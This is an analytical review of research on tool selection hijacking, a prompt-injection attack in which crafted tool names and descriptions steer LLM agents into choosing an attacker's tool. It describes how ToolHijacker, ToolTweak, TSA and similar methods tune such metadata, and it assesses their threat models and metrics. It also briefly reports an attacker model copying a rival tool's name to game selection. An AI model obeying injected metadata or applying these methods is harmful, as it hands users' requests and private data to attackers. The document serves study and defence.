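# Threat assumptions and experimental validity in studies of tool selection hijacking

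## What happens in a tool selection hijacking experiment?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a user's request by calling outside software, known as tools, such as a weather service, a flight search or a company database. The model ordinarily receives only a tool's metadata, not its code. The tool's developer writes this metadata, which consists of the name, the description and the parameter schema (the list of inputs the tool accepts). When several tools could do the job, the wording of the metadata can determine which one runs.

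Developers publish tools in registries, public catalogues such as Apify, mcp.so and PulseMCP, where users find them. Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for servers to offer tools to agents. The client is the application that connects the model to the tools, shows it their metadata and carries out the calls it requests. An agent's tool library is the set of all tools it can choose from, and may hold a handful or several thousand.

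Tool selection hijacking means writing tool metadata so that an agent picks the attacker's tool over others that could do the same task. It is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material that a language model should treat as data, in order to steer the model. This benefits the attacker because the selected tool receives the request, including any private details in it, and its output goes back into the agent's work.

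*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolHijacker, an automated method for writing such metadata. The study is a good worked example because it covers the whole path from request to choice. Shi and colleagues posted the first version on 28 April 2025, revised it twice that August, and published it at the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), a leading academic security conference. Some figures differ between the first version and the NDSS version, so it matters which version a quoted figure comes from.

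### One trial, from request to verdict

In their NDSS talk, Shi and colleagues gave the example of a user who asks an agent for a New Year's gift that costs under 80 dollars and has a rating of at least 4.5 stars. The agent's library holds tools for trips, email, courses, shopping and many other tasks.

A library of thousands of descriptions makes for a very long prompt, so the agent first narrows the field with a retriever, a component that finds the k tools most similar to the request. One encoder turns the request q into a vector, a list of numbers that captures roughly what the text is about. Another encoder does the same for each tool document d, which here means the tool's metadata. The retriever then scores every tool by the similarity of the two vectors (their cosine or their dot product) and keeps the k highest:

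$$D_k = \text{Top-}k_{\,d \in D}\; Sim\big(f_q(q),\, f_d(d)\big)$$

Here D is the library, and f_q and f_d are the two encoders. In the gift example, the retriever returns GiftTool, ProductSearch and ProductComparison. It scores each tool by comparing the query with the tool's text, which the tool's developer controls. The score doesn't reflect whether the tool works well or who published it.

Next, in the selection step, the program pastes the names and descriptions of the k retrieved tools into a prompt together with the user's request, with instructions before and after them. The instructions require the model to output only the name of exactly one tool from the list. An agent in ordinary use isn't necessarily forced to choose one. In the example without an attack, the model names ProductSearch, whose description mentions filters for specific needs.

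For the attack trial, the experimenter adds one entry, the malicious tool, to the library and runs the same two steps again. For the attack to succeed, the retriever must include the malicious tool among the k tools it keeps, and the model must then choose it. A script compares the model's output with the malicious tool's name and counts a match as a success for the attacker. Any other output counts as a failure, including a legitimate tool's name, a refusal, or a garbled reply.

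The trial stops there, so no tool runs, no data leaves the machine, and the imaginary user's request for a gift recommendation goes unanswered. "Malicious tool" therefore refers to the attacker's entry, whether or not the tool would do anything harmful if an agent called it.

### From single trials to percentages

A single trial has a yes-or-no result. To measure a rate, the experimenter chooses a target task (the kind of request the attacker wants to capture) and gathers m different phrasings of it, such as "What is the weather today?" and "Will it rain later?" Each phrasing is a test query, and the malicious metadata stays the same for every query.

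Shi and colleagues report two rates for the retrieval step. The hit rate (HR) is the share of queries for which at least one correct tool appears among the k retrieved. The attack hit rate (AHR) is the share for which the malicious tool appears there:

$$\text{AHR@}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{a-hit}(q_i, k)$$

The term a-hit(q_i, k) equals 1 if the retriever keeps the malicious tool for query q_i, and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) covers the whole pipeline. It is the share of test queries for which the agent selects the malicious tool:

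$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}\Big(E\big(q_i,\; \text{Top-}k(q_i;\, D \cup \{d_t\})\big) = o_t\Big)$$

E is the model, d_t is the malicious tool's document, o_t is the output that names the malicious tool, and the indicator 𝕀 equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Because the model can only name a tool that is in its prompt, the ASR cannot exceed the AHR for the same queries. Dividing the ASR by the AHR gives the share of cases in which the model picked the malicious tool after the retriever returned it.

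The experimenters also measure a baseline, accuracy (ACC), which is the share of queries for which the model names a correct tool when no malicious tool is present. Any tool on the list that the experimenters drew up for the target task counts as correct.

### ToolHijacker's design

Shi and colleagues took their legitimate tools from two existing benchmarks, MetaTool and ToolBench. The 199 tools from MetaTool originated as plugins for OpenAI's products. The 9,650 from ToolBench came from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services, and exclude duplicates and entries without a description. In the first version, they wrote seven target tasks for each benchmark and 100 phrasings of each task, giving 700 test queries per benchmark. The MetaTool tasks include finding pictures of space, polishing a résumé and choosing a Father's Day present. The ToolBench tasks include validating email addresses and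 managing bulk text messages.

The method produces one malicious tool for each target task. A person writes the tool's name. Its description has two parts, one for each step of the pipeline. One part describes what the tool supposedly does, in terms close to users' likely requests, so that the retriever ranks it highly. The other is meant to make the model choose it from the retrieved tools. The attacker cannot see the test queries, the library, the retriever or the target model, so they tune the description offline against a shadow setup with stand-ins for all four.

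Shi and colleagues tested two ways to tune the malicious tool's description. In the gradient-free method, one language model proposes wordings, and a second chooses among tools with each wording in place. The method keeps the wordings that most often get the malicious tool chosen for the next round. In the gradient-based method, the attacker needs to be able to read a model's internal parameters, which are used to calculate which small changes to the text would make the malicious tool more likely to be chosen. The finished descriptions are about as long as ordinary ones, so length alone would not reveal them.

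Shi and colleagues targeted eight models: four from Meta's Llama family, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They used four retrievers, of which three were open and one was a closed OpenAI model, text-embedding-ada-002. They set k to 5 except when they were deliberately varying it.

### What the experiment found

Before any attack, the agents chose tools well. GPT-4o picked a correct tool for all 700 MetaTool queries and 98.14% of the ToolBench queries, and the retriever found at least one correct tool for every query in both datasets. This baseline matters because hijacking the models' choices would have meant little if they had already been choosing haphazardly.

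Then Shi and colleagues added a single malicious tool. With the gradient-free method, GPT-4o selected it for 96.43% of the MetaTool queries (675 of 700) and 85.14% of the ToolBench queries (596 of 700). The AHR was 100% on MetaTool and 95.14% on ToolBench. So on ToolBench, the attack failed on about 5% of queries because the retriever left the malicious tool out, and on another 10% because GPT-4o chose a different tool. When the malicious tool was in the prompt, GPT-4o selected it for about 89% of ToolBench queries. The gradient-based method did slightly worse against GPT-4o, at 91.86% on MetaTool and 84.43% on ToolBench.

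The other models' results varied more than one might expect from the GPT-4o figures. With the gradient-free method, the ASR ranged from 83.43% (Claude 3 Haiku) to 99.71% (Llama 3.3 70B) on MetaTool, and from 77.57% (Llama 3 70B) to 93.29% (Llama 2 7B) on ToolBench. Llama 3.3 70B was also the attacker's stand-in model, so the attacker had prepared the text using the same model that was being tested. The GPT-4o and Claude figures are better evidence that the text works on models the attacker hadn't used.

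The claim about four retrievers has narrower evidence behind it than the claim about eight models. Shi and colleagues compared the retrievers on only one target task, searching for space pictures, with GPT-4o as the model. The gradient-free attack reached an AHR of 100% and an ASR of 99% with every retriever, but these results cover only 100 phrasings of one request. Most of the study's other side experiments used the same task and model. The task was also slightly easier to attack than average, since the attack's ASR across all seven MetaTool tasks averaged 96.43%.

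They also checked whether the malicious tool captures requests it was not written for. When they ran the space-picture tool against 600 queries from the other six MetaTool tasks, GPT-4o never selected it. An agent with such a tool in its library would behave normally on everything except the target task, so an owner who tested the agent on unrelated requests would notice nothing.

### Two versions, two sets of figures

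The version that Shi and colleagues prepared for NDSS uses ten target tasks per dataset instead of seven, which raises the number of test queries from 700 to 1,000 and changes the averages. The new ASR figures also appear in their conference slides. All the numbers below are for GPT-4o. The last three rows give the ASR of older attacks that they adapted for comparison: PoisonedRAG, which plants false texts in a knowledge base from which a model draws its answers; JudgeDeceiver, which targets models that grade answers; and a "naive" description that only orders the model to output the malicious tool's name.

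| | First version, MetaTool | First version, ToolBench | NDSS version, MetaTool | NDSS version, ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target tasks | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Test queries | 700 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy without attack | 100% | 98.14% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| AHR, gradient-free | 100% | 95.14% | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| ASR, gradient-free | 96.43% | 85.14% | 96.7% | 88.2% |
| ASR, gradient-based | 91.86% | 84.43% | 92.2% | 83.9% |
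| ASR, PoisonedRAG | 37.29% | 80.00% | 39.3% | 58.3% |
| ASR, JudgeDeceiver | 26.71% | 28.43% | 30.2% | 26.4% |
| ASR, naive | 4.14% | 27.43% | 6.0% | 24.8% |

ToolHijacker's figures barely change, and the largest difference is a three-point rise on ToolBench. PoisonedRAG's ASR on ToolBench, however, fell from 80.00% to 58.3%, and ToolHijacker's lead over its strongest rival there grew from about 5 points to about 30. If the seven original tasks kept their old scores, PoisonedRAG must have averaged only about 8% on the three new ones. Shi and colleagues may instead have rerun everything, in which case the drop has some other cause. Either way, a reader would conclude from the April text that ToolHijacker hardly improves on an older technique on a large library, but from the NDSS text that the improvement is large.

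The naive attack scores low mostly because retrieval fails. A bare order to pick a certain tool has nothing to do with space pictures or email validation, so the retriever seldom passes it to the model. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-4o resists such an order when it does receive one.

### The experimenter's choices

An ASR of 96.43% was measured with one set of tools, queries, prompt and scoring rule, all chosen by the researchers. Those choices can be judged by two standards from experimental science, and a study can do well on one and badly on the other. Internal validity is whether a number measures what it is meant to measure, which here depends on whether the crafted wording caused the agent to choose the tool or the agent would have chosen it anyway. External validity is whether the result carries over to agents that people have actually deployed.

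Internal validity depends heavily on the competing tools. A malicious tool described as doing what the user wants looks suitable to the model, and an agent with no preference among five suitable tools would pick it 20% of the time without any manipulation. Shi and colleagues controlled for this on the space-picture task by keeping the part of the description that covers the tool's function and removing the part aimed at the model's choice. The retriever still kept the tool for every query, but GPT-4o selected it for only 5% of them, compared with 99% with the full text. This is strong evidence that the crafted wording caused GPT-4o to select the tool on this task.

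It is less clear that the same holds on ToolBench, because the control in the first version covers only the space-picture task. Some ToolBench queries combine many requests. The sample query for the text-message task includes virtual phone numbers, shortened links, contact lists, delivery tracking, bulk sending and several other services. Each legitimate tool on the task's list covers only a small part of this, and the prompt allows just one choice. A tool with a broad description might therefore be chosen even without wording aimed at the model. The number k also matters, because it sets how many other tools appear beside the malicious one.

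Experimenters also choose the metric. Counting how often the output names the tool is easy and unambiguous, and it is the right measure for a claim about selection. It doesn't establish harm, which would require the client to make the call and the tool to do something damaging with it.

The sample is effectively smaller than 700 queries, because it consists of 100 phrasings of each of seven requests, and all the phrasings of one request face the same malicious text. If that text happens to suit the request, the attack will succeed on most of the 100 phrasings. The jump in the PoisonedRAG score shows how far an average of this kind may move when the tasks change.

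External validity depends partly on which tools the experimenter puts in the library. In the first version, GPT-4o's ASR was 11 points lower on ToolBench than on MetaTool. This comparison can't isolate the effect of ToolBench's almost fifty times larger library, because the two benchmarks also differ in their target tasks, the style of their descriptions and the number of correct tools per task. The experimenter also decides what the attacker knows. Shi and colleagues strictly limited the attacker's access to the target system but let the attacker know exactly which task the test queries would be about.

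In this experiment, a script takes the place of the client. It adds the malicious tool directly to the library, whereas a real attacker would have to publish the tool in a registry and wait for someone to install it. The script gives the model a single request with no earlier conversation, and no person approves the model's choice of tool before the script records it.

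## What is the attacker assumed to know?

A threat model describes what an attacker can see, change and try out before the attack begins. It affects the attack success rate (ASR) because the attacker uses this knowledge to tune the tool metadata. The measured ASR will be too high if researchers give the attacker more than a real one could get, and too low if they withhold something that any outsider could look up.

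Shi and colleagues call their setting "no-box", meaning that the attacker can neither look inside the target system nor query it. Four other studies make different assumptions. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) assumes an ordinary tool provider on an online marketplace who rewrites a tool's name and description to take calls from competitors. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (AMA; Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who publishes tools on a platform such as RapidAPI to collect private data. In *MPMA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker sells a paid MCP server and earns fees or advertising income when agents prefer it to its rivals. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) presents the most recent attack, TSA, in which the attacker imitates one legitimate tool and tries to make the copy's description look just as innocent.

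| Attack | Users' queries | Other tools | Retriever | Model | Feedback on selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker | Unseen, but the attacker knows the target task | Unseen | Unseen, including k | Unseen, and closed to the attacker's queries | Only from the attacker's stand-in model |
| ToolTweak | A sample | The whole tool database | Not part of the experiment | Architecture possibly unknown | Usage statistics from the platform |
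| AMA, targeted | Examples from open datasets | The agent's domain and tools | Not part of the experiment | Public interface only, no system prompt | Selection rate on a fixed set of queries |
| AMA, untargeted | Examples from open datasets | No knowledge of the agent's domain or tools | Not part of the experiment | Public interface only, no system prompt | Selection rate on a fixed set of queries |
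| MPMA | Not specified | Not specified | Not part of the experiment | No control over it | None |
| TSA | Unseen, so the attacker writes substitutes | Exact set unseen, but the attacker can collect public tools | Not part of the experiment | Unseen, and closed to the attacker's queries | Only from the attacker's stand-in model |

Differences in what the attacker knows can greatly affect the attack success rate (ASR). Mo and colleagues report an ASR of 81 to 95% in their abstract, but this range comes from the targeted setting. Without knowledge of the agent's domain and tools, the ASR was 83.10% on Google's Gemma 3 27B but only 23.10% on GPT-4o-mini. Their formula for scoring candidate descriptions also includes the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions written by its operator. Their threat model gives the attacker no access to that prompt, so a real attacker would have to use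 a guess in its place.

MPMA requires the least knowledge, since neither of its two versions uses any record of which tools agents pick. The simple version puts a word or sentence of praise in front of the tool's name or description, and Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 100% for it in most settings. In the elaborate version, GPT-4o rewrites the description as advertising, produces variants over several rounds and keeps the ones that look least suspicious.

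### How ignorant is the no-box attacker?

The no-box attacker knows the target task, and a language model wrote the five shadow queries based on it. Shi and colleagues produced the 100 test queries for the same task "through both LLM-based and human evaluations", and none of these is also a shadow query.

Machine learning researchers hold back test data in this way to check that a system hasn't merely memorised its examples. The check shows whether the attack works on new queries from the same source, but it doesn't establish that the attack would work on requests from real users, who are a different source. Someone who wants a weather forecast might ask whether to move a picnic indoors, halfway through a conversation about something else, and never use the word "weather". If the shadow queries and the test queries both resemble "Will it rain later?", the test can't show whether the attack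 would work on the picnic question. The retriever may rank the malicious tool lower for it, or the model may weigh the tool descriptions differently.

TSA has the same weakness, more visibly. For each task in their own benchmark, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten queries from the legitimate tool's name, description and parameter schema, then used seven for tuning and three for testing. Their attacker has no access to users' queries, but the same model wrote both the substitute queries used for tuning and the test queries from the same text.

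Shi and colleagues tested how many shadow queries ToolHijacker needs by varying the number from one to ten on the space-picture task, with GPT-4o as the target. The gradient-free method had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 92% even with a single shadow query. The gradient-based method's ASR rose from 32% with one query to 98% with seven. The retriever returned the malicious tool every time with both methods, so the whole difference arose in the selection step. This makes sense given how the methods work. The gradient-based method changes individual tokens (words or pieces of words) to make one output more probable, and with only one query it can easily find a text that suits only that query. The gradient-free method rewrites whole sentences, which are more likely to work for other queries.

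The 92% figure may arise because the description is so general that its wording hardly depends on the query the attacker started from, or because the 100 test phrasings are so alike that any one of them can stand in for the rest. Only testing with queries from another source could show which explanation is right.

The claim that the attacker needn't know the target model has better support. Shi and colleagues swapped out the attacker's own models and measured the attack success rate on all eight target models each time, again on the space-picture task. The gradient-free method uses two attacker models, one that proposes wordings and a shadow model that tests them.

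| What Shi and colleagues varied | Alternatives tried | Average ASR over the eight targets | Lowest ASR on any one target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model, gradient-free | 8 | 94.75% to 99.50% | 70% |
| Writing model, gradient-free | 8 | 69.00% to 99.00% | 43% |
| Shadow model, gradient-based | 2 | 81.38% and 96.50% | 34% |

Matching the shadow model to the target brought no clear advantage in the gradient-free method. With GPT-3.5 in both roles the ASR was 87%, but text tuned on Llama 3.3 70B reached 100% against GPT-3.5. The quality of the shadow model mattered more. Text from Llama 2 7B, the weakest shadow model, averaged 69.00%, while text from GPT-4o averaged 99.00%. In one odd case, text from Claude 3 Haiku worked on every query against the seven other models but on only 43% against Claude 3 Haiku itself. Each average comes from one task and apparently one finished description, so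 a ten-point gap between two shadow models may reflect a lucky or unlucky text rather than a real difference between the models.

The attacker also has to guess how many tools the target model will see. By default, Shi and colleagues gave the shadow setup five tools per prompt, the same number (k) they used in the target system. When they cut the shadow setup to two tools, raising the target's k from one to five reduced the attack success rate by 16% for the gradient-free method and by 50% for the gradient-based one. With five or more tools in the shadow setup, the results were stable. An attacker who doesn't know k can therefore avoid most of the loss by putting more tools in the shadow setup, so the match between the two values probably did little to inflate the main results.

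### ToolTweak's well-informed provider

Sneh and colleagues assume almost the opposite. Their attacker sees every tool in the database, how often agents call the attacker's own tool relative to its competitors, and a sample of users' queries. The attacker can change the tool's name and description but not its parameter schema, and may not know which model the agents run on.

Sneh and colleagues took their tools from ToolBench and built ten tasks, including weather forecasting, news retrieval, email validation, language detection and QR code generation. For each task, they picked five similar APIs to serve as tools and generated 100 user queries. They used no retriever, so the model always saw all five tools. In early trials, Qwen 2.5 strongly preferred whichever tool came first, so they shuffled the order. If a model called several tools at once, they counted only the first call.

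Each of the five tools serves in turn as the attacker's tool, and the attack runs for ten rounds. In each round, the agent answers the queries with the tool's current name and description in place, and a script computes the selection rate, the share of queries for which the agent picks the attacker's tool. A language model acting as the attacker then receives the competing tools' metadata and the earlier versions with their selection rates, and proposes a new name and description. The first round scores the unmodified tool. After the tenth round, the procedure returns the version with the highest selection rate.

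The reported figure is the average of these best rates over all tasks and tools. In the main experiment, the same model writes the attack and chooses the tools. For comparison, Sneh and colleagues also added the same promotional suffix to every tool's original description. The suffix contains praise for the tool and claims of popularity and outside endorsement.

| Selection rate | DeepSeek Chat | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | gpt-oss-20B | Grok 3 Mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
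|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.2% | 18.9% | 19.0% | 19.9% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| ToolTweak, best round | 81.6% | 48.7% | 73.6% | 50.7% | 34.0% | 45.9% |
| Fixed suffix | 68.7% | 56.1% | 76.4% | 89.5% | 38.1% | 61.3% |

The first row looks like evidence that the models had no preference among the five tools, but it isn't. Every query goes to at most one tool, so the five selection rates for a task add up to no more than 100%, and their average has to be about 20% even if the model picks the same tool every time. Individual tools started from very different places, and one geocoding tool (which turns addresses into coordinates) stayed at 0% for several rounds. Sneh and colleagues allow for this by also reporting the share of the available room that the attack gained:

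$$\text{Normalised improvement} = \frac{\text{best rate} - \text{original rate}}{100 - \text{original rate}}$$

A tool that goes from 20% to 60% has gained 40 of a possible 80 points, or 50%. A tool that starts at 70% can gain at most 30 points.

ToolTweak clearly changed which tools the models chose, but the effect ranged from 14 points on Llama 3.1 to 61 on DeepSeek. The abstract's "as high as 81%" is the result for the most susceptible of six models. Tool names accounted for some of the effect. In a separate test with two identical tools whose names differed only in the final number, Qwen 2.5 7B chose the tool numbered 1 in 72.6% of trials, and a small Llama model did so in 65.6%. ToolHijacker tunes only the description, so it makes little use of the influence of names.

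The suffix, a few sentences of boasting, did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models, and by almost 39 points on Grok 3 Mini. An attacker can write it without a list of competitors, sample queries or statistics, so on those five models, knowing more about the marketplace gave ToolTweak's attacker no advantage over the suffix. ToolTweak's rewrites survive paraphrasing better, however, and they did better than the suffix on DeepSeek.

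DeepSeek is also the only model on which Sneh and colleagues measured the value of each kind of knowledge:

- With two example queries instead of ten, the selection rate fell from about 81.6% to 74.4%.
- When the attacker could see its own tool but none of the competitors, the rate was about 73%.
- In what they call the "no knowledge" setting, with neither queries nor competing tools, it was about 60%.

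The last setting still includes the usage statistics, so the attacker can try a wording, see how often the agent picks it and try again. An attacker without those statistics could have used the suffix, which reached 68.7% on the same model. These results suggest that going from "no knowledge" to full knowledge adds roughly 20 points on a model that is unusually easy to sway. They don't show how much the feedback contributes, because every setting includes it.

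### The best of ten rounds

ToolTweak's reported selection rate comes from the same queries that guided its search. The published algorithm uses one set of queries in every round, gives the resulting scores to the attacker model, and selects the version with the highest score. The attacker model also sees a subset of these queries as examples. Sneh and colleagues define their main measure as the highest selection rate across all rounds, and they do not describe retesting the selected version on new queries.

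Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even when nothing has improved. Suppose an attacker tries ten wordings, and an agent would choose each of them for exactly 50% of all possible queries. On samples of 100 queries, the scores might be 47, 52, 44, 55, 49, 50, 58, 46, 53 and 46%, which average 50%. Reporting only the best score would give 58%, but the same wording would score around 50% on 100 new queries.

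The size of the effect is easy to estimate. The standard error of a rate p measured on n queries, meaning the typical distance between the measured and the true rate, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true rate is p = 0.5 and each round uses n = 100 queries, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores averages about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the expected best score is 50 + 1.54 × 5, or just under 58%. With ten queries per round, the standard error would be about 16 points and the expected best score about 74%.

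This arithmetic casts some doubt on ToolTweak's small effects but not on its large ones. If all ten versions of a tool had a true selection rate of 20%, the best round would show about 26%. Luck could therefore account for up to about 6 of the 14 points that ToolTweak gained on Llama 3.1, and up to about 6 of the 61 points it gained on DeepSeek. Averaging over 50 tools doesn't remove the problem, because each tool's best score is biased upward.

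The estimate assumes that the errors in different rounds are independent and that the ten versions of the tool are equally good. The errors probably aren't independent, since every round uses the same queries, and a query that favours one version will often favour the next. The versions also differ in quality, since the first rewrite brought the biggest gain on every model except Llama 3.1. Both facts reduce the inflation from luck. However, the attacker model rewrites the text in response to particular queries and competitors, so the final version may suit those better than others, which would inflate the result. The formula doesn't account for this kind of fitting, which can't be measured without new queries.

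The selection rule also affects two of the study's other findings. Sneh and colleagues count an attack as successful if the best rate exceeds the original rate. Since the first round scores the original tool, the best of ten can hardly be worse than the original, and a small chance rise in any later round counts as a success. They also report that the best rate keeps climbing after the first rewrite, by up to 20 points on DeepSeek. A running maximum cannot fall, so part of that climb would appear even if the later rewrites were no better than the earlier ones.

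The fixed suffix does not have this problem because it involves no choice among rounds. Comparing the two therefore favours ToolTweak, yet the suffix still did better on five models. ToolHijacker also avoids the problem, since Shi and colleagues tune on the shadow queries and measure the ASR on separate ones.

As a partial check, Sneh and colleagues ran transfer tests, in which they showed the best version from each attack to other models. DeepSeek picked the attacker's tool about 60% of the time on average, whichever model had written the text, compared with 81.6% in the main experiment. Gemini and Llama mostly picked it between 20% and 40% of the time. Some of the drop on DeepSeek must come from the change of writing model, and some may come from losing the benefit of the best round, but the tests can't separate the two. The 60% figure is more relevant for an attacker who doesn't know the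 target model, which the threat model allows.

### What a real attacker could find out

A real attacker would know more than the attacker in ToolHijacker in several respects. Registries are public, so anyone who can submit a tool to one can also read the descriptions of competing tools. Wang and colleagues note that users and platforms can likewise see the name and description of a tool on an MCP server, which gives an attacker reason to avoid conspicuous wording. An attacker could also easily pay for access to GPT-4o or Claude and test descriptions on the models that popular agents use. ToolHijacker's attacker has to invent substitutes for these readily available resources, so its ASR may be lower than a diligent attacker would achieve.

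It is hard to say how much more often ToolHijacker would succeed if the attacker had better information. On MetaTool, its attack success rate (ASR) against GPT-4o was already close to 100%, so better information could add little. The ASR on ToolBench was lower, which leaves more room for improvement. There the attacker could study the descriptions of rival tools to improve the malicious tool's rank in retrieval and to see what it is competing against.

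A registry lists thousands of tools, but it doesn't show which few a particular user has installed. ToolTweak's attacker tunes the text against the same four competitors that appear in the test. Even when Sneh and colleagues hid the competitors' descriptions from the attacker model, the selection rates it received were measured against those four. The tuned text may do less well against other tools.

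The feedback ToolTweak relies on is harder to obtain than its threat model suggests. Sneh and colleagues compare their procedure to A/B testing, in which a company tries different versions of a product on customers and keeps the one that performs best. But in the MCP workflow that Wang and colleagues describe, the client forwards a call only to the server that the model has chosen. A provider can therefore count the calls it receives but not the suitable requests that went to other tools, so it can't compute its selection rate. A marketplace could supply the missing figure if it routed all the calls itself, but not if it only listed servers.

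Sneh and colleagues told the attacker model in its instructions that it would receive a list of users' questions and learn, for each one, whether the agent had picked its tool. That is more than the usage statistics in the threat model, and it would require a platform to reveal individual customers' requests, including those that went to a competitor. The attacker would also need this information for ten successive versions of its tool while the other four tools stayed unchanged.

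After several failed attempts to raise its tool's selection rate, Gemini used its access to the competitors' metadata to give the tool the exact name of a popular rival. The model's interface rejects duplicate names, so Sneh and colleagues restored the tool's previous name.

An attacker who can't get feedback from live agents can use a stand-in model instead. In TSA, the attacker collects public tools, writes substitute queries and tests each description on the stand-in, which may choose the malicious tool, the legitimate tool it imitates, some other tool, or none at all. Each outcome leads to a different kind of revision, whereas a selection rate shows only how often the text failed. The attacker thus gets more detailed guidance than a platform's usage statistics would provide, without needing anyone's permission. The resulting descriptions also worked on models not used in the tuning, with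 an ASR of up to 92.13% on GPT-5. ToolTweak's privileged feedback is therefore a weak reason to dismiss high success rates in general, though a better one to doubt that a provider could reach ToolTweak's own figures by watching the marketplace.

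## How closely do the benchmark tool collections resemble real registries?

The experiments with ToolHijacker, ToolTweak and TSA all use fixed collections of legitimate tools. Other researchers had built most of these collections to test how well models use tools. Such a collection can represent a whole registry or a single agent's tool library, but it may model only one of them well, and the attacker's chances of success differ between the two.

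### Where the benchmark tools came from

MetaTool dates from 2023, and most of its 199 tools began as ChatGPT plugins, a feature OpenAI has since discontinued. Its designers wanted to test ordinary tool selection. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes four kinds of test case in it: telling apart tools with overlapping functions, choosing a tool to suit a particular user such as a student, recognising that no available tool fits, and picking several tools for one request. Each MetaTool task that Shi and colleagues designed for ToolHijacker has four or five correct tools in the library, so their experiment never includes a case where no tool fits.

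Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built ToolBench, described in *ToolLLM*, by collecting 10,853 tools from RapidAPI and dropping those that returned errors or were otherwise unreliable, which left 3,451. On RapidAPI, a tool is a whole service that may offer several APIs, meaning separate operations such as looking up a singer or listing that singer's albums. The 3,451 tools offer 16,464 APIs in total.

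Shi and colleagues built ToolHijacker's larger library from the 16,464 operations, so its 9,650 "tools" are operations too. Their list of correct tools for the fitness task, for example, includes three entries from one service, Health Calculator API, each for a different calculation. The library therefore covers at most 3,451 independent services, and a malicious tool faces fewer than 9,650 separate competitors.

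Shi and colleagues removed 6,814 entries, or 41%, during cleaning, but don't report how many were duplicates and how many had no description. Copies of a legitimate tool would have competed with the malicious tool for the five places in the prompt, so removing them helped the attacker. Entries without a description would seldom have ranked high enough to reach the prompt, so removing them probably changed little.

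ToolBench's metadata is also older than MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. Qin and colleagues collected documentation that service providers had written for human programmers, who can try a service before committing to it. MCP server developers know that a model will read their descriptions and act on them.

Dai and colleagues built TSABench with 144 tools from the official list of MCP reference servers. They gave each tool a task that no other tool could complete. GPT-4o wrote the queries, and they checked them by hand. These tools are closer to what agents use now, although tools on an official list are probably better maintained than those in an open registry.

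Dai and colleagues also tested TSA on MCP-Atlas, a 2026 benchmark with 220 tools from 36 real MCP servers. People wrote its 1,000 tasks, of which 500 are public. Each task takes three to six tool calls across several servers.

| Collection | Date | Size | Source of the tools | Correct tools per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool | 2023 | 199 tools | Mostly OpenAI plugins | 4 or 5 in ToolHijacker |
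| ToolBench | 2023 | 16,464 operations, 9,650 after cleaning | RapidAPI | 8 or more in ToolHijacker, 5 in ToolTweak |
| TSABench | 2026 | 144 tools | Official MCP reference list | 1 |
| MCP-Atlas | 2026 | 220 tools | 36 MCP servers | Several, used in sequence |

### What real registries contain

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) surveyed published MCP servers. The researchers sampled servers from Smithery, a registry that listed over 7,000, and added popular entries by hand from a second registry, Docker MCP Hub. They launched every server, discarded those that were empty or failed to start, and merged those with identical features. This left 1,470 servers with 12,643 tools.

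Most servers had four tools or fewer, but a few very large ones raised the mean to about 8.6. The largest had 256 tools, and each of the next ten had more than 100. Some popular servers were also large. GitHub's had 91 tools, and Playwright's, which controls a web browser, had 29.

Someone who connects ten servers of average size has about 86 tools, and adding GitHub's server brings the total to around 177. MetaTool, TSABench and MCP-Atlas, with 144 to 220 tools, are about as large as a heavy user's library. TSA's main tests give the model only 10 or 20 tools at a time, which is more like the library of someone with a few small servers. Microsoft notes that OpenAI accepted no more than 128 tools at once and advised developers to stay below 20.

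ToolBench is far too large to represent one person's installed tools. It better represents an agent that searches a whole catalogue. Microsoft mentions one such catalogue, from the automation company Zapier, with 30,000 tools. There, the malicious tool has to outrank thousands of others to reach the model's prompt. An agent with 40 tools may not need a retriever, and then the malicious tool appears in every prompt. ToolHijacker's retrieval failures on ToolBench, about 5% of queries, would disappear for that agent. Considering library size alone, the attack success rate on ToolBench is therefore too low an estimate for a small installation.

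A larger library also makes tool selection less accurate when there is no attack. Llama 3.3 70B picked the correct tool for 81.7% of Dai and colleagues' queries when it had ten tools, but for only 62.5% when it had forty. Dai and colleagues drew the additional tools at random, so most were unrelated to the request. An attack rate measured in a setup with near-perfect accuracy, like the one in ToolHijacker, may not carry over to an agent that already makes this many mistakes, and it isn't obvious whether the rate would rise or fall.

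### Near-duplicates

Developers repeatedly publish the same kinds of tool. Microsoft found that 775 tools, about 6% of the total, shared a name with a tool on another server. The most common shared name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers, followed by "get_user" and "execute_query" on 11 each. Many other tools had different names but similar purposes, and Microsoft gives 23 examples of names related to web search.

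A tool's name is only a rough guide to which other tools it competes with. Two tools called "search" may look through different databases, and tools with unrelated names may do the same job. The 23 search tools include one for academic papers and one for phone apps, neither of which could replace a general web search. The survey's figures also understate duplication, because the researchers merged identical servers before counting. They did not report how many they merged, so the survey can't show how many exact copies a registry contains.

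How this affects an attack depends on whether the agent searches the registry or only its own library. If it searches the registry for a web search tool, dozens of tools have similar descriptions but the search returns perhaps five, so a malicious tool can easily be left out. ToolHijacker's target tasks on MetaTool have at most five correct tools each, so the malicious tool has far fewer close competitors there. For popular functions, the near-perfect retrieval on MetaTool probably overstates how often a malicious tool would be retrieved from a full registry.

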